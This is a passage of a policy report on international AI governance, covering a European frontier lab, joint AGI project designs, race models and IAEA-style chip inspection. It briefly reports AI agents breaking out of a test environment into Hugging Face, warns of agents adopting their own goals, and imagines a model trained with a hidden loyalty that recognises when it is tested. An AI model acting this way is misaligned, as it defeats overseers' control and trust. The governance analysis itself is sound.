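| Resources | Contributions scaled to national income | €30–35 billion over three years | Over €1 billion, mostly from companies |
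| Results | Open | Open, licensed or kept inside, depending on the danger | Open science as an ambition, with licences undecided |

The researchers will work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientists. A model of the physical world might predict what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out. According to Libnanews, the founders want to fund work that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Hoos and Irgens would recognise this funding gap.

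Safety is not among the stated research aims. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory is part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. That effort is understandable after the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models in June. But the project's named chip partner is also American, so the US government can restrict the supply of its chips too.

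Before the earlier initiative was due to launch, the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* praised it for seeking "more reliable" models and asked its founders to define a mission centred on interpretability, robustness and human control. EFAI's leaders could still define such a mission when they choose their first programmes. They are due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, more than a year after the earlier initiative's planned launch.

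### How far 100 million hours go

A hundred million GPU-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. That would be a very large amount of computing for a university, but modest for a frontier company, even in 2024. Juijn and colleagues noted that Elon Musk's xAI had just started using a cluster of 100,000 chips that year, and that Oracle was reportedly building one of 200,000 for OpenAI. The planned Oracle cluster was more than 17 times as large as one with 11,400 chips.

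EFAI's yearly allowance of 100 million chip-hours would be enough to train about 14 models like GPT-4 if the laboratory did nothing else. This assumes that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Each chip would then perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, giving a yearly total of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Juijn and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at roughly 10²⁵ operations. Newer chips would do several times better than the H100. But Juijn and colleagues also expected the clusters that American companies were planning for 2028 to 2030 to train models with at least 10,000 times GPT-4's computation, which is more than 500 times EFAI's yearly total.

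This also assumes that the chips are in one place. Computing time is much easier to divide than a particle accelerator, so each government can offer hours on a machine in its own country. The launch documents do not name the sites. If the hours are spread across many machines, they will suit small experiments but not one large training run.

EFAI may get more computing power from another EU scheme. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro* reports that the Commission wants companies to build seven "gigafactories", data centres for training AI. Four would have 25,000–75,000 chips each and three would have 40,000–100,000 each, for a total of 220,000–600,000. Even the smallest would have more than twice EFAI's allowance. The total investment could reach €30 billion, about what the Centre wants for its whole laboratory, but no more than 35% would be public money. The Commission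 plans to choose the companies by early 2027, and they will then have 18 months to build. Nobody has promised EFAI any of the chips, and the companies will want paying customers.

The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year, and cites an estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one from 2027. At that rate, a model that cost €1 billion in 2027 would cost about €43 billion in 2030. That is more than the entire budget the Centre proposes, so even the ambitious plan might not be enough to stay at the frontier. Cost growth will probably slow, because few companies could pay for it either.

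A small laboratory can still do useful research. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that achieved impressive results with relatively few resources. New learning methods usually start in small experiments, and researchers can study many kinds of failure in models that anyone can download. The British institute estimates that these models are only months behind closed ones in hacking. But some dangers may appear only in the strongest models, and to study those, the laboratory would have to ask companies for access, as a testing institute does.

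### Another runner in the race

At the summit where EFAI began, President Macron said that Europeans had to accelerate, adding, "We can win this race and we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). This is an alarming way to talk about a new laboratory for anyone who thinks competition makes developers careless.

The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives some idea of how the number of teams affects the risk. In the version where five teams face an 80% chance of disaster, adding a sixth raises it to 83%. Merging the five into two would cut it to 50%, and with a single team it would be zero. So a shared laboratory increases the risk if it joins the race as another team, but reduces it if it replaces other teams. Brundage's proposal would replace them, while EFAI leaves every existing company in place.

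The model assumes that every team's ability is drawn from the same range. EFAI, with 11,400 chips, is hardly in that range, so for now it adds very little to the danger. But this will remain true only as long as EFAI fails to do what Macron wants. The Centre's design has the same problem, because the institution is meant to be able one day to "responsibly push the envelope" on the most advanced systems in the world.

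Supporters hope that a non-profit laboratory would be under less pressure to release a model before a competitor does, and that companies might copy its safety rules. The argument has some merit, but OpenAI's history is discouraging. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work for the good of humanity. Four years later it created a profit-making arm, largely because it needed far more money for computing. A public laboratory whose costs grew 3.5 times a year would feel the same financial pressure, and the politicians on its board would also have to answer to voters who had been told that Europe would win the race.

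A stronger reply is that Europe could gain influence by building capable laboratories of its own. Governments that depend entirely on American models have little to offer in negotiations over how to control those models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a plan for a partnership of middle-sized powers, argues that having its own AI would give such a group more weight in global governance. It also argues that important industries will want reliable AI before they use it widely, and that these countries are well placed to supply it. If so, a laboratory could compete on reliability without being first. So far, though, customers have not punished the leading companies much for being unreliable.

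### Whether research is the bottleneck

A CERN for AI could also distract governments from enforcing rules on AI companies. Ministers like to announce laboratories because they bring jobs and prestige, whereas enforcement brings complaints and lawsuits. If the main problem is that developers skip precautions they already know about, funding more research would let governments avoid dealing with it.

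The July break-in supports this view. OpenAI could have kept its agents away from Hugging Face with basic cybersecurity, without any new discovery. Europe also has cheaper options. The annual budget of the Centre's proposed laboratory could pay for roughly 150 testing institutes the size of Britain's. A few more inspectors with legal powers might have done more good in July than a very large research programme.

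But the UN's scientific panel also warned of agents that adopt goals of their own, and an inspector cannot order a company to use a remedy that nobody has invented. Frazier describes research and regulation as a cycle in which studies of a risk lead to recommendations, regulators act on them, and the remaining questions lead to new studies. A safety laboratory would supply only part of that cycle, because it would still need a regulator to act on its findings. The critics say such a regulator is missing.

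Research can also reduce the need for enforcement by helping careful developers compete. In the two-developer game, a careful developer facing a fast rival wins 20% of the time. Suppose a public laboratory publishes a safety method that saves enough time to raise this to 25%, without changing the chances of disaster. If its rival is careful, a developer now gets 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 40 by going fast and 42.5 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it gets −2.5 by going fast and 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 − 20 = 0 by being careful. Being careful is now better whatever the rival does, even without inspections or fines.

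If the prize doubles to 200, however, the careful developer's chance must rise above 31% to have the same effect. And the method helps only if it saves time. A technique that makes models safer but slower to train would leave the developers racing as before, unless somebody required them to use it.

The distraction argument is therefore convincing against a laboratory like EFAI as a safety policy, since its founders didn't set out to study safety. It is much weaker against a laboratory that looks for cheap and practical safety methods. Hassabis, at least, wanted an inspectorate alongside his laboratory, and the two need not cost similar amounts.

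### Secrets and salaries

A shared AI laboratory can't simply adopt CERN's rule of open publication. Particle physicists could publish openly because discoveries such as the Higgs boson had little commercial value and no company was competing to make them. AI companies, by contrast, earn billions from their models and guard both the weights and the methods. Publication can also help attackers, since a method for finding weak points in software can be used to defend a hospital or to attack it.

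The Centre's tiers deal with this fairly well in principle, but someone must assign each programme to a tier before anyone knows what it will discover. A project to make models reason more reliably could start in the lower tier, with partners at a dozen universities, and then turn out to make the models much better at planning attacks. By then the knowledge would already have spread. Putting every doubtful project in the upper tier would avoid that, but would lose most of the benefits of working together. The laboratory would also be another attractive target for spies.

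Hiring and keeping staff is another problem. CERN kept physicists by building machines they could use nowhere else. An AI laboratory with 11,400 chips can't do this, because AI companies have more chips and pay better. Google DeepMind has offered leading researchers millions of dollars in shares, according to Juijn and colleagues. They also report that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe stay to work there, while more than 13% leave for the United States. European salaries would have to rise substantially to compete for the very best researchers.

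A public laboratory can instead offer the freedom to publish, including results that embarrass a company. A researcher at OpenAI who finds that a popular training method makes agents deceitful may not be allowed to tell anyone outside the company, but at a public laboratory she could publish the finding for every developer to learn from. This freedom is probably worth more for safety than a few thousand extra chips. But the pledges to EFAI come mainly from companies with an interest in selling chips and computing services, and they might dislike a paper arguing that people should train fewer large models. CERN's founders put the duty to publish into the convention itself, so that no sponsor could quietly remove it. The seven governments have until spring to adopt a similar duty, with an exception for findings that would help attackers.

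## Joint projects to build and own advanced AI

In a joint development project, several states or companies would build the most capable AI systems in the world and own them together. The project's board would decide which countries could use a system, whether armies could, and when to train the next one. If AI does most intellectual work by then, whoever governs the project may govern much more than AI. The stakes are therefore much higher than for EFAI, which would probably do little damage if it trained a mediocre model or licensed a good one to the wrong company.

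*AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an extreme case. In these plans, AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world. The project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice. Forethought admits that this scenario is speculative, but even if the project gained much less power, people would have good reason to compete for votes on its board.

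### One owner for the atom

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. A group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which relied heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, then worked out what the United States should propose. The group thought inspection alone would fail. If every country could run its own enrichment plants, a country could use a lawful plant as cover for cheating, and inspectors would soon know less than the engineers they were watching.

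They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would itself control the uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. Countries could run safer activities under licence. Nobody would have to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one would break the rules. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

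Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his negotiator, presented a stricter version of the plan on 14 June 1946. He wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no country able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls would come later. The veto would stay. At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it tested two at Bikini Atoll that July.

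At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then blocked it in the Security Council, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether either government really wanted a deal, but the order of the steps was enough to prevent one. Baruch proposed that the Soviets open their territory and give up their bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko proposed that the Americans disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The Soviets also expected the United States and its allies to outvote them in the Authority, so the veto was their main protection. An AI project that includes rivals would face the same difficulty, since the leader would have to share its lead before knowing whether it could trust the others.

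### Intelsat's shrinking majority

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, avoided this problem by starting with friendly countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, recounts its history. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. One of the ideas he accepted was a global satellite system.

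The United States could have built the satellite system alone. The telephone company AT&T was already planning one, but its satellites needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. The government wanted to reach poor countries before communism spread to them. In 1962 Congress therefore set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with foreign partners. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat.

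Members invested capital and paid for the service. In return they got satellite links, a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and under the rules its share could never fall below 50.5%.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the Americans needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. On some matters, including budgets and launches, if the members had not agreed after 60 days, the Americans needed only another 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

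The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time for the moon landing. The Americans had promised to renegotiate in exchange for the quick start. New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the network the United States used. COMSAT also had to hand over management by 1979.

Intelsat later lost business to national satellites, regional systems and fibre-optic cables. Competition made it cut prices in rich countries, and its rules required the same cuts in poor ones. After the Cold War the United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill abroad. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

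Intelsat's history is good evidence that a dominant country will accept some limits when it wants partners. It is weaker evidence that the limits would hold against a government determined to break them, because Intelsat was of little use for conquest and armies had their own satellites. The United States also accepted a smaller share later because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought points out that if the American lead in AI grows, the United States may be less willing to accept a similar deal.

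### Four designs

The most drastic plan resembles the Baruch Plan more than Intelsat. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would require cloud companies to prevent anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than GPT-4 took. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. If it couldn't prove that, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

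The consortium would first produce scientific advances, perhaps in medicine, that all members would share. States could join without getting access to the most sensitive research. *Taking control* (2023) also recommends the consortium and promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so readers can't tell who would oversee the AI. They also deliberately don't address whether governments would agree to the ban.

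MacAskill is much more specific in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he says the details are almost certainly wrong. His "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. He leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, to improve the chances that China will join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its models. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations.

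The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow would need two-thirds of the votes.

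That limit is weaker than it looks, because companies' shares carry no votes. If every share had a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, which is nearly everything the other founders hold. But if companies buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of the 77 percentage points that carry votes, or 67.5%, and needs no other member's votes. Forethought's summary includes a second condition, the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which the voting clause in the draft treaty omits. Any ally negotiating such a treaty should insist on including it.

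Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the allies to have no votes in this public-private partnership. The US government would consult allied governments and companies and then decide. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and talent, much as they do for the F-35 fighter. Belfield argues that their ability to leave would still restrain the US government. But the computers would be in the United States, so an ally that left after the model was trained would probably leave without it.

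The partnership would start with a pilot. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Other developers could then join it or work with older chips. They wouldn't be banned, but the effect may be much the same for a company that can't buy the newest chips.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more ordinary companies build AGI while people and governments all over the world buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. He thinks investors' property rights may survive a crisis better than a new treaty would, partly because so many powerful people would lose money if a government violated those rights.

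This design is the closest to what already exists, and Anthropic's sale of shares in November moved the industry further towards it. But owning shares does not make up for having no say in how people may use the model. A Brazilian who bought Anthropic stock in November could lose access to its next model as abruptly as foreigners lost Fable 5 in June, and would have no vote in Washington.

Shareholders may not have much say inside the company either. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 900 of every 1,000 shares were in the lowest class, 90 in the middle and 10 at the top, the top class would have 10,000 of the 11,800 votes. Whoever held that 1% of the shares would control about 85% of the votes, although Bostrom would ideally spread both shares and votes widely.

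| Design | Owner | Members | Other frontier developers | Control over the finished system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium | Any state that accepts the ban | Illegal | The consortium, with no voting rule |
| Forethought | States and investors, with 52% for the US | Nine founders, then others | Only with the project's permission | Weighted votes, with two-thirds for major decisions |
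| Belfield | The US, its allies and companies | Democratic allies and Western companies | Absorbed by controlling who gets chips | The US government |
| Bostrom | Shareholders worldwide | Anyone able to invest | One company or several | The company's board, within the host's laws |

### The national alternative

A country could also build advanced AI without partners. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Bostrom associates the idea with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected a contest between an American project and a Chinese one.

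A national project needs no treaty, and one government can guard it more easily than nine could. Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The national project comes first for security but last for avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. The allied project comes first on five of the seven and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern makes sense, because a rival government has more reason to fear a secret attack from a project that one leader controls than from one in which allies would have to agree to the attack.

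The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is a worrying precedent for political control. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, yet only a few members of Congress knew about it, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that large organisations can keep secrets. They don't mention that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

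Britain's experience should also worry anyone who relies on an ally's promises. Britain gave the Manhattan Project scientists and research, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 President Roosevelt promised not to use the bomb against others without British consent. Britain consented in July 1945. A year later Congress banned sharing atomic secrets, even with allies, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to consent to the bomb's use.

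### A year ahead, with a captured board

Suppose nine democracies found a joint project on Forethought's plan. It employs nearly everyone in the West who can build a frontier model, and its newest system is a year ahead of any other. That system can handle tasks three to eight times as long as its nearest rival can, based on the trend in task length that the UN Panel cites. The American president then replaces the country's representative on the board, who has 52% of the votes, with a loyal friend.

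The project postpones the system's release for more safety tests. Meanwhile, the president's staff use the system to look for weaknesses in state election computers and to work out which judges and generals might be open to pressure. They also have it help train its successor, which will secretly favour the president. At first, outsiders see nothing unusual, because a careful project might also delay a release, test for security flaws and use one model to build the next.

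The case against a joint project rests on three claims, which the example helps to separate:

1. Merging the developers ends a dangerous race.
2. It also removes rivals who could have exposed or resisted the abuse.
3. The project's own rules can't do the rivals' job.

Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, but if China kept its own project, two teams would still be racing. With two teams, the chance of disaster in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is 50%. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a merger might make China hurry. A bigger Western lead would give the project more time to pause, but politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find a pause hard to defend. Governments could also slow several companies through regulation without merging them.

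Rivals would help in three ways. They have the experts to recognise a manipulated model and a motive to publicise it. They also force one another to sell their best systems, so other people have similar tools to defend themselves. And it's harder for a government to control four companies than one. In the example, an engineer who discovers the plot has no competitor to tell or to work for. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' rules, she could also go to prison for revealing secrets, and a non-compete clause would keep her out of similar work.

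The events of 2026 give less support to the idea that rivals check one another. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, disclosed it, and METR investigated it, but neither competes with OpenAI in building frontier models. The leading American companies are also subject to the same government, which took Fable 5 off the market in one evening. And a rival a year behind may be unable to detect what the leader's system is doing. Rivals are best at checking one another when they're close in capability, which is also when they have the most reason to cut corners. Merging therefore gives up less of this checking if one developer is already far ahead, although it also does less to slow the race.

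The third claim matters most. Forethought asks what would stop a project that already had enormous power from ignoring its checks and balances, and knows of no plan that seems close to robust enough. There are three main replies.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

One reply is to divide the keys. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it. Suppose any two of nine countries should be able to recover the secret. The secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country gets a different point on the line. Any two countries can use their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one country alone learns nothing, because lines of every slope pass through its point. Requiring six countries instead of two works the same way with a more complicated curve.

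Forethought's plan would encrypt each finished model and require six of the nine founders to unlock it. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal group wanted to spread out atomic plants. Every founder's leaders would also have access to kill switches. Belfield suggests using chips that begin a large training run only after all parties have approved it.

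This would make it much harder to steal a stored model or train one in secret. But the president in the example doesn't need to steal anything, because the other founders have already unlocked the model for testing and his people are in the building. A kill switch helps only someone who knows something is wrong. New Zealand's prime minister would have to shut down the world's most valuable computers on a suspicion, against the wishes of her country's most powerful ally. Divided keys can also block good decisions, since any four founders could refuse to unlock a model that the others urgently needed for defence.

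Another reply is to keep several projects. Hadshar and Tom Davidson prefer this option in their analysis for Forethought, though they are very unsure. It would preserve some independent experts and some competition for customers, but the race to build advanced AI would also continue.

Bostrom hopes that rivals who own shares in one another's projects will race less. The race model, which he helped to write, gives an idea of how much this could reduce the risk. With five teams, halving the enmity between them would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%, and the chance reaches zero only when enmity falls to a fifth of its original level. Bostrom accepts that, at present, shares alone won't persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects. Shared ownership could also make the companies less willing to expose one another, because doing so would cost their own investors money.

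The last reply is to limit what the project may do with its own models. It could be allowed to train and test them but required to leave sales to outside companies, which would adapt the models and compete for customers. Forethought mentions bans on political lobbying and on investing in the media. A stricter rule could require the project to give testers from every member country each new system on the same day its own staff get it.

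This addresses the harm in the example, all of which is done before release, but it would be hard to enforce. Testing a system for security flaws is a legitimate internal use, and so is having it help to build the next one. The difference between testing an election computer's defences and planning an attack on it may be clear only from detailed records, which somebody independent of the board would have to read. Forethought's draft treaty would also forbid the project from making its AI loyal to one country or person, but testers can't be sure of finding a hidden loyalty, because the model may recognise when it is being tested.

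The safeguards would work better together, and best if the other members kept their current control over something the project needs. The Dutch company ASML makes irreplaceable machines for producing the best chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the industry. If the Netherlands could stop deliveries as soon as its testers lost access, an American president would have a reason to let them back in. In Belfield's partnership, the allies would start with no formal rights and would need to use this leverage to get them.

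The objection is therefore strong against a national project, and nearly as strong against a partnership in which one government makes the decisions. It is weaker against a coalition whose members can withhold chips or the machines that make them. But that power won't last, because, as Forethought notes, the United States will depend less on its allies once it has enough chips to build AGI. A Dutch threat to stop delivering chipmaking machines could be persuasive while the project was still building its data centres. By the time a captured board had a system a year ahead of everyone else's, it might already own all the chips it needed.

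## International inspection and limits on development

States that don't want to build advanced AI together can still agree on limits and send inspectors to check that developers follow them. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed an international body that could help with this and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is a useful model partly because of its failures. It had been inspecting Iraq for years before it discovered in 1991 that the country also had a secret nuclear weapons programme.

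### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so the IAEA, founded in 1957, keeps track of nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept its checks, which it calls safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear material. The checks work roughly like this:

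1. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and reports any changes.
2. Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the operator's books. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything.
3. The agency works out a balance. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find only 546 kg, 4 kg are missing from the accounts.
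4. The agency asks the state to explain the gap, which may come from a measurement error or from material stuck in the pipes.
5. If the explanation isn't good enough, the agency's director general tells its board, on which 35 states sit. When the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Accounting works much better for solid objects, which inspectors can count one by one, than for liquids and powders.

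Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect only the plants and material that a state had agreed to submit. The treaty widened the agency's job to all the nuclear material in a member state, but in practice inspectors mostly checked what the state had declared. India, which had not joined the treaty, made its 1974 nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that the agency did not inspect.

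Iraq took advantage of this. It had joined the treaty, and for years inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for all the declared material. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They found a huge uranium enrichment program that Iraq had never declared, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha itself. When they tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment that June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

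The agency then greatly broadened its inspections. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites. Inspectors also began to use satellite images and to wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can show that someone has enriched uranium in a building. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires participating states to declare far more, including uranium mines and the production of parts for enrichment machines, and allows inspectors to visit at 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states now apply it.

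Better detection did not make the rules easier to enforce. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let inspectors see two suspected waste sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

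### What an AI inspector could count

Specialised chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, because developers need thousands of them for months to train a frontier model. Belfield proposes giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique number in a registry, tracking it as it changes hands and auditing owners at random. States without certified oversight of AI developers could not import the best chips. Controlling chips should in one respect be easier than controlling nuclear technology, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

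Inspectors would also need to know how many missing chips should worry them, a threshold equivalent to the 8 kg of plutonium. This number depends on how much training computation a treaty allows. The lowest limit Scholefield and colleagues found is in a draft treaty by the campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The table shows how many chips would reach that limit and three others in 90 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the figure used above for EFAI.

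| Training computation | Where the limit appears | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | Less than one |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti and Wasil's separate plan for an international consortium | About 320 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | About 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | About 32,000 |

A single chip would reach the lowest limit in 29 days. To enforce it, inspectors would have to watch university departments and quite a few hobbyists. If the limit were 10²⁶, they could concentrate on large companies.

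Checking registered chips would be fairly easy. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips in one data centre but has secretly moved 3,200 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 100 of the declared chips, chosen at random, would miss this only if all 100 were still there. The chance of that is 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 4%, so an afternoon's inspection would catch the company about 96% of the time.

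As in Iraq, undeclared activity is the harder problem. A state could smuggle in chips, or keep some that it bought before the registry existed. With cooling, 3,200 chips need perhaps 4 or 5 megawatts of electricity, which is normal for a commercial data centre, so a satellite would not reveal much. A much larger training run would be very hard to hide. Belfield thinks that one of 2 × 10²⁹ operations may be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses.

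Inspectors must also find out what the declared chips are doing, because a data centre that runs models for customers can also train them. Belfield suggests anonymised usage reports. He also describes a proposal to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return an answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but it may also be serving customers, so a late answer would justify further questions but wouldn't prove cheating. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets.

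The rules would also have to define training carefully. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement about whether to count only pre-training or also the computation that developers use to improve and run a model afterwards. If a treaty counted only pre-training, a company could stay within the limit by keeping that stage small and doing most of the computation later.

### What has no nuclear counterpart

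An inventory check can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the owner has 8 kg less, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the owner still has them. The thief also needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it. Inspectors could only try to prevent the theft by checking the developer's security. Belfield uses a RAND scale with five security levels, and wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

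Better algorithms would also make the treaty's limit harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 3,200 chips today would take 400 in three years. The limit would have to fall just as fast, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. They also could not confiscate the ideas behind the algorithms, which researchers take with them when they change jobs.

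Developers may also learn to train one model on many clusters in different places, each too small to attract attention. Belfield accepts that his scheme would make much less sense if this became practical, if algorithms improved greatly, or if larger models stopped being better.

A chip registry would not have prevented the July break-in either, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a leak in their test environment. An AI agency would therefore need people who can inspect test environments as well as people who can count hardware. The environment inspectors might be more useful at present, since they can find leaks that companies can then fix.

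The last step of the nuclear procedure, a report to the UN Security Council, would be the hardest to apply to AI. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution, so neither would have much to fear from a report. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises from mandatory inspection, and they let the IAEA inspect only the civilian plants they volunteer. If an AI agency copied this exemption, it could not require inspections in the countries that build frontier models.

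### Inspecting projects, certifying countries or banning training

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" mostly want an agency that inspects AI projects directly. Belfield's version would promote research and access to AI while also monitoring safeguards. A company would notify its own government before a large training run and eventually submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. The agency would check how well these national systems worked and inspect data centres.

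The number of inspections needn't be large. Belfield expects international rules to focus on five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year, for a total of at most 20 runs a year. By comparison, the IAEA covers more than a thousand nuclear facilities. Belfield also proposes building his agency gradually, starting with joint tests and a network of safety institutes, then negotiating safeguards at AI summits, monitoring compliance and finally trying out inspections. The tests and the network now exist, but there are no safeguards that an inspector could enforce.

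In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a less intrusive approach, in which an International AI Organisation would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries the chips and other inputs needed to build AI. Military AI would be exempt.

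Civil aviation works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well states supervise their airlines. It can't ground a plane, but its members can act when another state doesn't meet the standards. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's regulator did not meet the international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. The US had assessed the Mexican regulator, not each airline, but the airlines lost business, which gave them a good reason to want a better regulator.

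Certification keeps company secrets within each country and lets countries reach the same standard in different ways. But it relies on national regulators, who may want their own companies to win, and on other members being willing to punish failures. Refusing everything made with American AI could soon mean giving up most new software, a much greater loss than refusing new flights from Mexico, and few governments would accept that over a bad audit.

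A treaty can also limit development. Scholefield and colleagues propose one that would let developers exceed a computing threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its management. A network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Britain's institute, which at present can examine an unreleased model only when its developer agrees, would become part of this network.

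Other drafts are stricter. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge, under which only a joint international laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, a model from 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is close to Bilge's upper limit. Miotti and Wasil want the members of their treaty to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

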